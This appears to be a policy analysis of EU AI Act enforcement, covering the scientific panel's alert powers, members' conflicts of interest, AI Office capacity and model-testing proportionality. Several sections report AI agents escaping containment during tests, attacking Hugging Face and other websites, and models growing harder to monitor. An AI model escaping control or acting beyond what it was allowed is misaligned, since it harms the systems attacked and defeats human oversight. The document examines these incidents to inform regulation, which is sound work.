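| Request for measures (Article 93) | For risk mitigation, an evaluation that raises serious concern | Comply with its duties, reduce the risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model |
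| Designation as a model with systemic risk (Article 52) | Grounds to treat its capabilities or impact as equivalent to those of models above the threshold | Take on the Article 55 duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents |

After an alert, an evaluation must take place before the Commission can demand mitigation, and that could take a long time. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the same problem could arise again. The response to an urgent alert about an American model may therefore have to wait for the US government.

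### Does the Commission's discretion weaken the alert?

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Recital 163 sounds firmer because it describes alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the article leaves out. The Office has to consider the alert and decide whether to act, and it can lawfully decline.

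There is a good case for not letting an alert open an investigation automatically. If 31 votes were enough to open one, the panel would become an enforcement body, though most of its members work part-time and no voter or parliament can remove them. Companies would lobby individual members before each vote and perhaps sue them afterwards. The Commission would have a strong reason to appoint cautious people, and members might hesitate to warn about a risk they were only fairly sure of. Because someone else decides what follows, the panel can limit itself to the scientific question of whether there is reason to worry.

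But discretion also lets the Commission shelve a sound warning for reasons unrelated to science. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An official who must either close an alert or start a trade dispute may underestimate the scientific evidence.

The regulation does little to discourage this. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for help. But when it closes a qualified alert, the most serious warning the panel can give, it does not have to explain its decision to anyone. It also does not have to tell the AI Board, because the duty to inform the Board applies before the Office launches measures.

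On balance, it is reasonable for the Commission to decide whether to act on an alert, but not to close one without explanation. If it had to give the panel and the Board written reasons, it would still be free to refuse, and Member States would have a chance to object while the risk was still current. The Commission could add this duty by amending its own regulation, without reopening the AI Act.

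### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

More than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models took part in the July intrusion into Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The panel already existed, but Article 90 is in the same part of the Act as the Commission's powers of investigation, which did not apply until 2 August. The panel therefore probably could not have issued a formal alert until the next working day, Monday, 3 August.

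The panel would almost certainly have used the first ground, because the second would have added something only if the models were not yet in the systemic-risk class.

The panel could easily have shown a concrete, identifiable risk, because the event had already happened and OpenAI had acknowledged it. The panel would have had to identify the two models and explain why the same thing could happen again.

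Hugging Face is an American company, so in August the panel would have had to base its case for a risk at Union level on the platform's European users, or on the likelihood that the next escape would hit European systems. By October the case was easier to make. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that agents had attacked European websites as well as American and Australian ones. But in November the Commission was still asking the companies which incidents had occurred in Europe.

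**Showing that the Act applies.** The agents escaped during a test. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) report a dispute over whether the Act covers models at that stage. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say it does not cover testing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects that claim for escapes that affect the EU market.

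The panel had several ways to approach the problem. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would shift attention from the escaped model to the company's procedures. If OpenAI was already selling either model in the EU, the panel could have based the alert on that and avoided the question of testing. An alert needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so the panel could also have stated the legal doubt openly and left it to the Commission's lawyers.

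At the start of August, the panel's available evidence would have been the companies' public statements and press reports. On 21 September it could have added *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), in which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its assessment. The UN General Assembly set up this separate body of 40 experts, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs it, also sits on the EU panel. The UN experts found that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They were careful not to predict a severe loss of control. Their brief would have supported the claim of a continuing risk, but the EU panel would still have had to supply the evidence specific to Europe.

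The panel lacked inside information. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but the regulation gives panel members no automatic access to those reports. Its procedure for sharing documents covers answers to new requests and does not mention material the Office already holds. The reports were also incomplete. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some cases from the press.

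If members had based the alert on public information, taken two weeks to draft it and one week to vote, and the Office had used its full two weeks, the decision would have been due on 7 September. Requesting OpenAI's documents would have extended the process to 11 weeks, ending on 19 October: perhaps a week to find 20 supporters, two weeks for the Office to decide on the request, three for OpenAI to reply, two for drafting, one for the vote and two for the Office's final decision.

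The Office did not wait for an alert before sending its first requests for information on safety and security in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* attributes these requests to the Commission's ordinary powers. Questions specifically about the escapes came later. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the approach to October, so there may have been an earlier round.

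A quick alert could therefore have forced a decision about this incident one to two months before the Office asked its specific questions. That gain is uncertain, since the Office could have closed the alert on the ground that its general requests were already under way.

A public alert would also have answered a political complaint. In late July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, said Europe's response to the intrusion "has been silence", as Soares reported. The Commission could not yet use its powers, but the panel could have prepared a warning for the day those powers began.

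The Office can also learn about risks outside the complaints channel for downstream providers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report what they know about a provider. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.

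None of these channels works well for a company that an escaped agent has attacked, unless the company also builds products on the model concerned. It can write to the Office informally or bring its evidence to members of the panel, who can use it in an alert. This could be one of the better uses of qualified alerts in a case like Hugging Face, where the victim may know things that the developer has missed.

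### The special meeting of 9 October 2026

Virkkunen called the panel to a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission lists the subjects as incidents of loss of control, the monitorability of models, and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, for example by reading its intermediate reasoning. In her speech, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models. The problem evidently extended beyond the two companies that the Commission later questioned.

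The questions that the Office then sent to those two companies, with the panel's input, only partly match the agenda. Besides containment failures, they covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither the Commission's summary nor the newsletter mentions a question about recursive self-improvement. The Office may have dealt with that topic elsewhere, or may have judged that it had no clear legal basis for asking.

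The panel informally helped bring about the same first step that an alert can lead to, without the 31 votes needed for an alert or the 20 needed for a request of its own. Such cooperation is probably the best way to use the panel most of the time. However, the Office decides which questions to send, and suggesting a question gives members no right to read the answer and does not trigger a two-week time limit.

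In early December, Bloomberg reported that unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Uuk also reports an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

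### Has the panel issued an alert?

No qualified alert is publicly known. The European Commission's account of the panel's second regular meeting, published on 25 November, mentions questions from members but no alert. Press reports on the investigation don't mention one either. If an alert had prompted the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission would have had little reason to hide it, because the backing of 60 independent scientists would help it defend the case.

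This evidence is fairly good for alerts that led to action and poor for the rest. Alerts are not on the list of things the secretariat must publish. Opinions are, and an alert arguably counts as one, since warning the Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68. Even then, the exceptions for business secrets and the EU's strategic interests could cover most of an alert about a foreign company's unreleased model.

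The panel could have sent an alert in September, and the Office could have closed it two weeks later, without anyone outside learning of it. Nothing suggests that this happened. The Commission could easily settle the question, without revealing any company's secrets, by publishing each year how many alerts it has received and how many it has closed without action.

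## What happens when the people who test models also advise the regulator?

Members of the scientific panel cannot work for an AI provider, but they can run organisations that the AI Office pays or that test providers' models, and at least two do. The Office can exclude such a member from a particular task or vote, but it doesn't have to tell the public whether it has done so.

### The ban and the declarations

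The European Commission's regulation on the panel bars members from being employed by, or having a contract with, any AI system provider during their two-year term if this could affect their independence. This includes companies that sell AI recruitment software as well as companies like OpenAI. The call for applications was stricter, because it applied the ban from the day a candidate applied and omitted the condition about independence.

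The ban applies to the individual expert but not to the expert's employer. A member may still own a provider's shares, have left a provider shortly before applying, or receive money from the Commission. This narrow scope was probably deliberate. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the consultation draft of October 2024 required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, and the final text reduced this to independence from providers.

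Members must disclose many of the ties that the ban permits. The European Commission's declaration form defines a conflict as an interest that "may compromise or be reasonably perceived to compromise" someone's capacity to act independently and in the public interest. It asks applicants about:

- jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal work in the past five years
- a say in the decisions of an organisation active in the field, or a vote on its scientific advisory body, in the same period
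- research support in the past five years, including support for the research organisation they belong to
- current shareholdings worth more than €10,000, or carrying at least 5 percent of the votes
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work could affect
- expert testimony, and posts in which they represented interests or defended an opinion on AI, in the past five years
- relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents

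Apart from the shareholding threshold, the form doesn't require amounts, so a consultant who earned €500 from a provider can give the same answer as one who earned €200,000.

The form is also vague about non-profits, which include some of the most important evaluators. It uses "legal entity" for businesses and other organisations with significant commercial funding, and "body" for governments and non-profits. The question about paid jobs mentions only legal entities, so, read literally, it doesn't require a member to declare a salary from a non-profit evaluator. However, the question about decision-making would cover the evaluator's director, and a final catch-all question could cover other staff.

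Article 68(4) requires the AI Office to have procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts. Officials check declarations of interest, partly against public information such as publications. If they find a conflict, they can reject the candidate, exclude a member from certain meetings or drafting work, or require the member to abstain from a discussion or vote.

The Commission publishes the declarations only while a member serves, and takes technical steps to keep them out of search results. It doesn't have to publish its assessment of them, so outsiders can see a member's ties but may not learn whether officials thought they mattered. The panel's rules of procedure, which don't appear to be public, must add detail on independence.

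### Different rules for contractors

The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs Commission spending, uses "conflict of interest" mainly for people on the buying side, such as an official with a personal stake in who wins a contract. The Commission must also check that bidders have no conflicting interests that could harm how they carry out the contract. An organisation that earned most of its income from OpenAI might have such an interest if the contract required it to test OpenAI's models. The Commission must also reject a bidder that helped prepare the tender documents if its involvement distorted competition and no other remedy is available.

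Once a contract is signed, the Commission's standard terms normally require the contractor to prevent conflicts of interest, report any that arise and pass these duties on to staff and subcontractors. A search did not find the equivalent clause in the safety tender, but it probably follows the standard one.

Under these rules, an organisation can build the Commission's tests while earning money from the companies under test, if the Commission accepts the arrangement. A panel member who personally had the same contract with a provider could lose their seat. This difference is hard to justify, because whoever chooses a test's questions can influence the result at least as much as a panel member who comments on it later.

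### Panel members who run testing organisations

Adam Gleave has the clearest overlap with a contractor. He co-founded and heads FAR.AI, according to *Individual Signatories*, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' list of supporters of its public appeal for international limits on AI. FAR.AI works on Lots 1 and 4 of the safety tender.

The Commission probably considered FAR.AI's bid and Gleave's application to the panel at the same time, since the deadlines were 20 days apart. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* appeared four months before Gleave's appointment, and the regulation required him to update his declaration before taking his seat, so officials almost certainly knew of the connection.

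Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has a different kind of tie, because his organisation's work is for the developers themselves.

There may be more overlaps. The European Commission's online list gives members' names and nationalities but not their employers. It therefore doesn't show whether Markus Anderljung still worked at GovAI, a subcontractor on Lot 1, when the panel began, or how many members come from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents.

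There is no sign that any of these members has broken a rule. The difficulty is that the rules permit most of these ties and leave officials to handle them case by case.

### When the Commission pays a member's employer

The ban doesn't apply to Gleave's position, because the ban concerns contracts with providers. It is less clear whether the declaration form covers FAR.AI's contract. The form's question about research support includes support from governmental bodies to a member's organisation, but its examples are grants, sponsorships and fellowships, whereas the Commission is buying a service.

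According to the European Commission, the panel's first work will cover the subjects of both of FAR.AI's lots. If Gleave helped review the thresholds for biological tests, he would be assessing work his own organisation is responsible for.

The tie could also affect advice that doesn't concern FAR.AI's work directly. An organisation that sells evaluations benefits when the panel recommends more of them. A member who learns early what the Office wants to buy has an advantage in the next tender. A member whose organisation depends on the Office for income may also be slower to criticise the Office, although the panel is supposed to give independent advice.

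The Commission can manage most of this by not having Gleave draft or review anything connected with the two lots. He could still present FAR.AI's methods to the panel and answer questions, and he could work freely on other subjects, such as loss of control. The regulation already requires the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks. Publishing the exclusions would let outsiders check whether it does so.

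### When a member's employer works for a provider

If Apollo has a contract with OpenAI, Hobbhahn still complies with the wording of the ban as long as he has no such contract himself, even though the head of an evaluator has an obvious interest in keeping its clients.

When the Commission appoints experts to test a model, it must also look at any staff and resources they share with a provider. A panel member would therefore face closer scrutiny before testing a model than before voting on a qualified alert about it.

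If an evaluator works for one developer, an alert about a rival's model could also help that developer. A member could therefore honestly declare that their organisation had never worked for the company named in the alert and still have an interest in the outcome.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't solve the problems that confidentiality creates. Contracts between evaluators and developers often restrict what the evaluators may reveal, so a panel member who works for an evaluator might know about a dangerous result and be unable to tell the panel. The member also can't tell colleagues at work what they have learned on the panel. A large organisation can assign different staff to each client and limit what they share with each other, but this doesn't work for its director, who supervises all of them, and it is difficult in an organisation with a few dozen employees.

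### When an alert rests on the employer's own tests

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model without being paid by anyone and finds that it hides some of its actions from users. The evaluator publishes the result, and members of the panel propose an alert. The evaluator's director sits on the panel but has no contract with the provider, so the ban does not apply.

The director still has a conflict under the form's broad definition, because their reputation depends partly on whether colleagues accept the test. Officials could require the director to abstain, but abstaining has the same effect as voting against an alert, so the people most likely to discover a danger would make it slightly harder to issue a warning. Changing this would require amending the regulation, since the panel's own rules can't lower the required majority.

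Abstention is still the better choice. If an alert passed by one vote, cast by the person who ran the test, the provider's lawyers could easily challenge it. The director should explain the test, hand over the data and leave the drafting and voting to others. If time allows, a second team should repeat the test before the vote. That would strengthen the alert more than any declaration of interests.

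### Is the field too small for stricter rules?

The main argument against excluding people with such ties is that too few experts would remain. While the Commission was choosing the panel, Zenner wrote that the best people in AI often have links to industry through research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work. He considered this acceptable as long as enough members had no such links and the panel was impartial as a group.

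The European Commission chose 20 organisations for its workshop on external evaluators, which gives a rough idea of the size of the field. Not all evaluators can test every type of risk. Evaluators often gain experience with the most advanced models by working with the developers, because outsiders rarely get the necessary access any other way.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, that AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks to gain indirect influence over regulators. It says conflicts of interest must be eliminated because nobody can manage them reliably. In its view, the EU already funds enough excellent academics to fill the panel, and experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

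ICCL also makes a legal argument, citing a March 2024 judgment in which the drug company D&A Pharma successfully challenged a Commission decision because the procedure had not been objectively impartial. Under that standard, a legitimate doubt about the safeguards can be enough, even if the company can't prove that an expert was biased. An alert from the panel is further removed from a final decision, since the Commission has to make its own assessment before it acts. But the legal risk grows if the Commission relies on the panel's advice at several stages of the same case.

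Zenner is right about membership, because a panel without people who have tested advanced models would struggle to judge whether a company's tests were any good. ICCL's letter also concentrates on industry money and contains little about members whose organisations the Commission pays.

However, his test judges the panel's impartiality as a group, which is too weak a standard for its daily work. Even if fifty members have no ties, someone on the three-person team that reads a provider's documents may have a client whose interests are at stake. With 60 people to choose from, the Commission could keep experienced evaluators on the panel and still require all three people on such a team to have no ties to the company concerned, its direct competitors or the contractors under review.

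### Lessons from the food safety authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency, has dealt with similar problems for much longer. Its panels of outside scientists assess products such as pesticides and food additives, and many experts on these products have worked with the companies that make them.

Under an older procedure, the head of the EFSA unit that supported a panel decided whether a member's declared interest was a conflict. That official also needed the panel to finish its work, and so had a reason to be lenient with a useful expert. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors reported that none of the four EU agencies it had examined, including EFSA, managed conflicts of interest adequately, although it considered the policies of EFSA and the medicines agency the most advanced.

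The AI panel has a similar weakness because the AI Office needs the experts' advice and also helps to run the secretariat that identifies their conflicts of interest. Someone outside the Office, such as a Commission ethics official, could decide the difficult cases instead.

EFSA tightened its policy in 2017. The new rules included two-year cooling-off periods for certain past interests and limited private funding to 25 percent of an expert's research budget. A similar cap would suit AI evaluators, because it permits some work with industry but excludes people who depend on it. If it applied to the whole organisation's budget, it would also cover directors such as Gleave and Hobbhahn, whose personal contracts are a poor guide to where their organisations' money comes from.

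EFSA's declarations are also more informative. In one that EFSA received in January (EFSA, 2026), an expert listed work on conferences and studies about food law and put its effect on annual earnings at 0 percent, so a reader can see that the tie is financially trivial. The AI panel's form could have members state what share of their income, and of their employer's, comes from each provider and from the Commission.

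Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of members' declarations of interests, while the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. The AI panel publishes more than the climate panel, but it has no comparable committee, so it relies on outsiders to notice problems in documents that the Commission keeps out of search results.

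Rotation would help only slowly, because members' terms run until mid-2028 and the Commission can renew them repeatedly. FAR.AI's contract should run until about early 2029, so the overlap could last throughout the panel's first term. For the next term, the Commission could rotate rapporteurs between subjects and use its reserve list to replace members whose organisations have become major contractors.

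## How much scientific work does the Commission do itself?

About 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Some have published research on how to test models, and the Office has run hacking tests with other governments' institutes. The unit probably has the expertise to tell contractors what to build, but it is too small to check everything they deliver, especially outside cybersecurity.

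### The safety unit

Published counts of the unit range from 36 to just over 40. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, gives 37. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (quoted by Pisonero Hernández). The New York Times reported the latest figure, about 40, in late September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

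Staff turnover or different ways of counting could explain such small differences. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people, but Soares gives 38 as the size of the existing unit, so AP probably mistook the team for an expansion.

The Office as a whole has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission wanted 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit (Euronews (2024)). By autumn 2025 the Office had a little over 125 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In July 2026 it had 145, about 15 fewer than it had planned to have by the end of 2025.

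The safety unit went without a permanent head for a year and a half. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, stood in until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but tportal notes that he has not worked directly on AI safety, so the unit's scientific depth has to come from his staff. Transformer names three of them: Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the American think tank RAND; Simon Möller, who came from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

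### Forty more posts, and what they pay

In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts to fill during 2027. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four profiles. The function groups in the table are the EU's bands for contract staff, and IV is the highest.

| Profile | Function group | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | IV | Develop benchmarks, evaluate models, investigate possible infringements |
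| Legal officer | IV | Investigate possible infringements, help write guidelines and secondary legislation |
| Operations specialist | IV | Track dealings with providers, support procurement and contract management |
| Paralegal | III | Research the law, manage case files and deadlines |

The Commission hasn't said how many posts each profile will get. It will divide the posts mainly between the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. It may cancel or postpone recruitment if the EU's budget negotiations go badly.

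Recruits start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend up to a total of six years. The safety contracts should run until about the end of 2028, so a specialist who joins in mid-2027 and gets no extension would leave before the contractors do. Applicants must pass a multiple-choice test and be EU citizens, which excludes many people at British and American testing organisations, including some whom the Commission can hire as contractors.

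The call gives no salaries. Transformer found that the Office advertised vacancies in 2025 at $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The Office can't match this, though some people will accept lower pay for the sake of public service. The British institute is a more realistic competitor, because it can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, 90 of them technical, and at least two AI Office employees moved there that year.

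Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament Zenner worked for, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units combined. Even if all 40 recruits joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people.

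### The Lead Scientific Adviser

The Lead Scientific Adviser is responsible for the scientific approach to general-purpose models across the Office. The job advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), particularly emphasised testing and evaluation, in close cooperation with the safety unit. In practice, the adviser should be able to tell a head of unit when a contractor's test does not measure what the contractor claims.

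The scientific adviser post stayed empty for about two years. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported the vacancy in June 2024, and the Commission still had no adviser in December 2025. The Office wrote the safety tender and received the bids without a scientific adviser or a permanent head of safety.

By the start of enforcement in August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Advisor at the AI Office. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his research as the verification and control of stochastic systems, which behave partly at random. Verification means establishing, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system will stay within set limits. His research is useful training for judging what a test can and cannot establish,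 though nobody can yet verify a large language model in this strict sense.

Abate is also one of the three Italians on the scientific panel. The European Commission still listed him as a member on a page last updated on 5 November 2026. The page mentions the special meeting of 9 October, so somebody edited it after he became an adviser. He therefore probably held both roles in early November, at least formally, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

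The ban on ties to AI providers doesn't stop a panel member from also advising the Office, because the Office is not a provider. But panel members may not take instructions from anyone, and an adviser to the Office would normally answer to its management. Abate could also help the panel write a recommendation and then advise the Office on whether to follow it. It would be better for him to leave the panel, and the Commission could fill his seat from the reserve list. Until the seat was filled, an alert would need 30 votes instead of 31.

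### Help from other EU bodies

The Joint Research Centre helps run the panel's secretariat and does some research with the Office. Its clearest published contribution is a paper on the burden of testing, which two of its scientists in Seville wrote with Office staff. The Joint Research Centre also hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which takes part in the AI Board.

The cybersecurity agency ENISA supports DG CNECT and its cybersecurity unit. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. So the Office can turn to a second public body with relevant specialists for hacking risks. No comparable support is publicly known for biological risks or loss of control.

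### How much testing may the Office demand?

EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it cannot order every conceivable test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, examines what this means for AI. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) traces the collaboration to a workshop that the Office held in April 2025. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit the Office.

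The paper turns the three legal conditions for proportionality into questions about a test:

- Suitability: does the test provide enough information about the risk?
- Necessity: would another test provide at least as much information with less burden?
- Balance: does the burden clearly outweigh the value of the information?

A test is more informative if it resembles real conditions, detects changes in a model's performance, is directly relevant to the risk and follows sound measurement practice. A test's burden includes the cost of developing and running it and how much it intrudes on the provider's business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model.

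Suppose the Office can give each test of a strong model a score for information, and has set a minimum of 40 points. The numbers here are invented:

| Test | Information | Burden (staff days) | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 30 | 1 | Unsuitable, because it is below the minimum |
| Short simulation | 50 | 3 | Possible choice |
| Expert interviews | 45 | 4 | Unnecessary, because the short simulation provides more for less |
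| Long simulation | 80 | 10 | Possible choice |

The Office must then choose between the short simulation and the long one. Both lie on the Pareto frontier, so the Office cannot get more information without placing a greater burden on the provider. The choice depends on how dangerous the model seems, how sure officials are of that estimate, and how large the provider is, since a burden that is minor for OpenAI could be excessive for a start-up.

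One test may be more realistic and another statistically more reliable. No single score ranks them, and Mougan and colleagues accept that someone must judge which difference matters. The value of a test also depends on the model. If a weak model fails an easy quiz, it almost certainly can't do the harder task, so the quiz alone may be enough. Mougan and colleagues therefore recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones until the evaluators are sufficiently confident.

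The paper illustrates this with three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown security holes in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap but gives the model strong hints, including the section of code that contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and costs more. CyberGym covers the most cases and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the other two only if there are signs of higher risk. Vasilios Mavroudis co-wrote both the paper and HonestCyberEval, but the paper openly describes the test's limits.

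The easy first test will save little work on the most advanced models. A model that can break into networks on its own will pass it, so officials will learn little from the result about how dangerous the model is. The test is more useful for the many models near the legal threshold.

The paper leaves three questions for further research: how much information is the minimum, when two tests count as equally effective, and how to make tests less burdensome without losing information. Officials can therefore use its framework to explain a decision, but it gives them no formula for making one. The explanation could still help in court, because EU judges allow the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments. Providers can use the same framework to argue that a less burdensome test would have been enough.

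Half of the authors work outside the Commission, including two at SaferAI, which belongs to the Lot 1 consortium. Two others, Mario Fritz and José Hernández-Orallo, later joined the scientific panel. People who advise the Commission or sell it services therefore do some of its own research in this field.

### Testing agents with other governments

The Office also has practical testing experience. It belongs to an international network of government AI institutes, which held joint tests in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) also lists Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants.

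The third joint testing exercise had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI, the British institute, says that the other two were the UK and Australia, and that the three tested two open-source models, labelled Model E and Model F. The three wanted to know how to test more independent behaviour in hacking tasks and which settings affect how reliable the results are.

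The Commission's main lesson was that small changes in the design of a test can significantly alter its results. The part on fraud and leaks also showed a risk in using one language model to grade another. The grading models disagreed with human graders in about 23 percent of cases for one tested model and 28 percent for the other. In most languages they were also more lenient than people, because they missed nuances. If a contractor graded 1,000 runs this way, more than 200 of the grades might differ from a person's.

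The exercise gave the Office practice in running agent tests alongside an experienced institute. But the testers chose open-source models, which anyone can download. They didn't have to negotiate access with a provider, work around its filters or defend the result against its lawyers, as experts appointed under Article 92 may have to do.

### Can the Office check its contractors' work?

The Office seems able to write a sensible specification, since the safety tender put risk models before tests. A paper in Science by the Office's staff also gives criteria that officials could use to reject a weak proposal.

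Checking what the contractors deliver will be harder. If 25 of the unit's 40 people have technical backgrounds, there are five for each of the five risk lots, but they also have to read providers' safety reports, prepare questions for companies and judge external evaluators. If they spent a fifth of their time on the contracts, the equivalent of five full-time people would be supervising the roughly 20 specialists whom the six lots can pay for. That would be enough to review the specialists' work but not to repeat it.

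Office staff could check a contractor's results by rerunning a sample. Suppose a contractor reports that an agent succeeded in 30 percent of 200 attempts at a task. If staff repeat the task 50 times under the same conditions, and the contractor's figure is right, they should normally get a rate between about 17 and 43 percent. A rate of 60 percent would show that something was wrong, but a rate of 35 percent would not rule out a small mistake.

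Rerunning a test doesn't show whether it was the right test. To challenge a threshold for biological weapons, an official has to understand which laboratory steps are difficult, but the unit's known strength is cybersecurity. The Office doesn't publish its staff's specialisms and may well have a biologist, but one person would struggle to scrutinise the work of a consortium of six organisations. The Commission is looking for technology specialists for 2027, including people with expertise in particular risks. Until they arrive, a review by the panel would help most with the biological and chemical work.

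## Do these channels build research capacity or only buy compliance support?

The three channels mostly buy compliance support, services that help the AI Office check whether companies meet their legal duties. They build much less research capacity, meaning people, methods, tools and institutions that can keep producing new knowledge about AI risks after a contract ends. In July 2026 the Commission acknowledged part of the problem and promised to establish an evaluation capacity in the EU, but by early December it had apparently announced neither a budget nor a legal form for it.

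### Five tests

Five questions help to tell research capacity from compliance support:

- Publication: can outsiders read the methods and results?
- Reuse: who may use the tools afterwards?
- Retained skills: can the Office's own staff do the work once the contractor or expert has left?
- Spread: can more European organisations do this kind of work than before?
- Continuity: does the funding or the legal mandate go on after the first contract or term?

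A purchase can fail all five and still be sensible. When an environmental inspector pays a laboratory to analyse river water, only the result remains, which is fine because the method is settled and plenty of laboratories can do the work. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have no settled method and few providers, so whatever the Commission's money leaves behind will affect how well it can enforce the Act in a few years' time.

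| Test | Safety tender | Appointed experts | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Mostly no. The new tests are private to the Commission. | Mostly no. The Commission gets the results, and a provider sees them if they support findings against it. | Yes on paper. The secretariat must publish opinions, with wide exceptions, but none had appeared by late November 2026. |
| Reuse | Partly. The Office can rerun the tests on new models, but other researchers have no assured right to them. | Unknown. No terms of appointment are public. | Yes for published advice, but the panel has few tools of its own. |
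| Retained skills | Partly. Office staff join the risk workshops, but the safety unit is small. | Little. Experts take their experience with them, and confidentiality limits what they can share. | Partly. Staff work with members for at least two years. |
| Spread | Partly. Most of the Lot 5 team is from the EU, but two of the three Lot 1 partners are American. | Possibly. A call for a standing list could bring in new people, but none is known. | Partly. Members come from all 27 EU countries, but they serve as individuals. |
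| Continuity | Not yet. The contracts should end around the end of 2028, and no successor is known. | No. The Commission appoints experts case by case. | Yes. The panel has a basis in Article 68, though paid work depends on the Office's requests. |

How much skill the AI Office retains from the tender depends on how its officials and the contractors work together day to day. Officials who approve a finished threshold without having debated it in a workshop won't know why it is, say, 10 percent and not 20, and will need the contractor again when a new model makes it obsolete. It is unclear whether officials are taking part in these debates or only approving the results.

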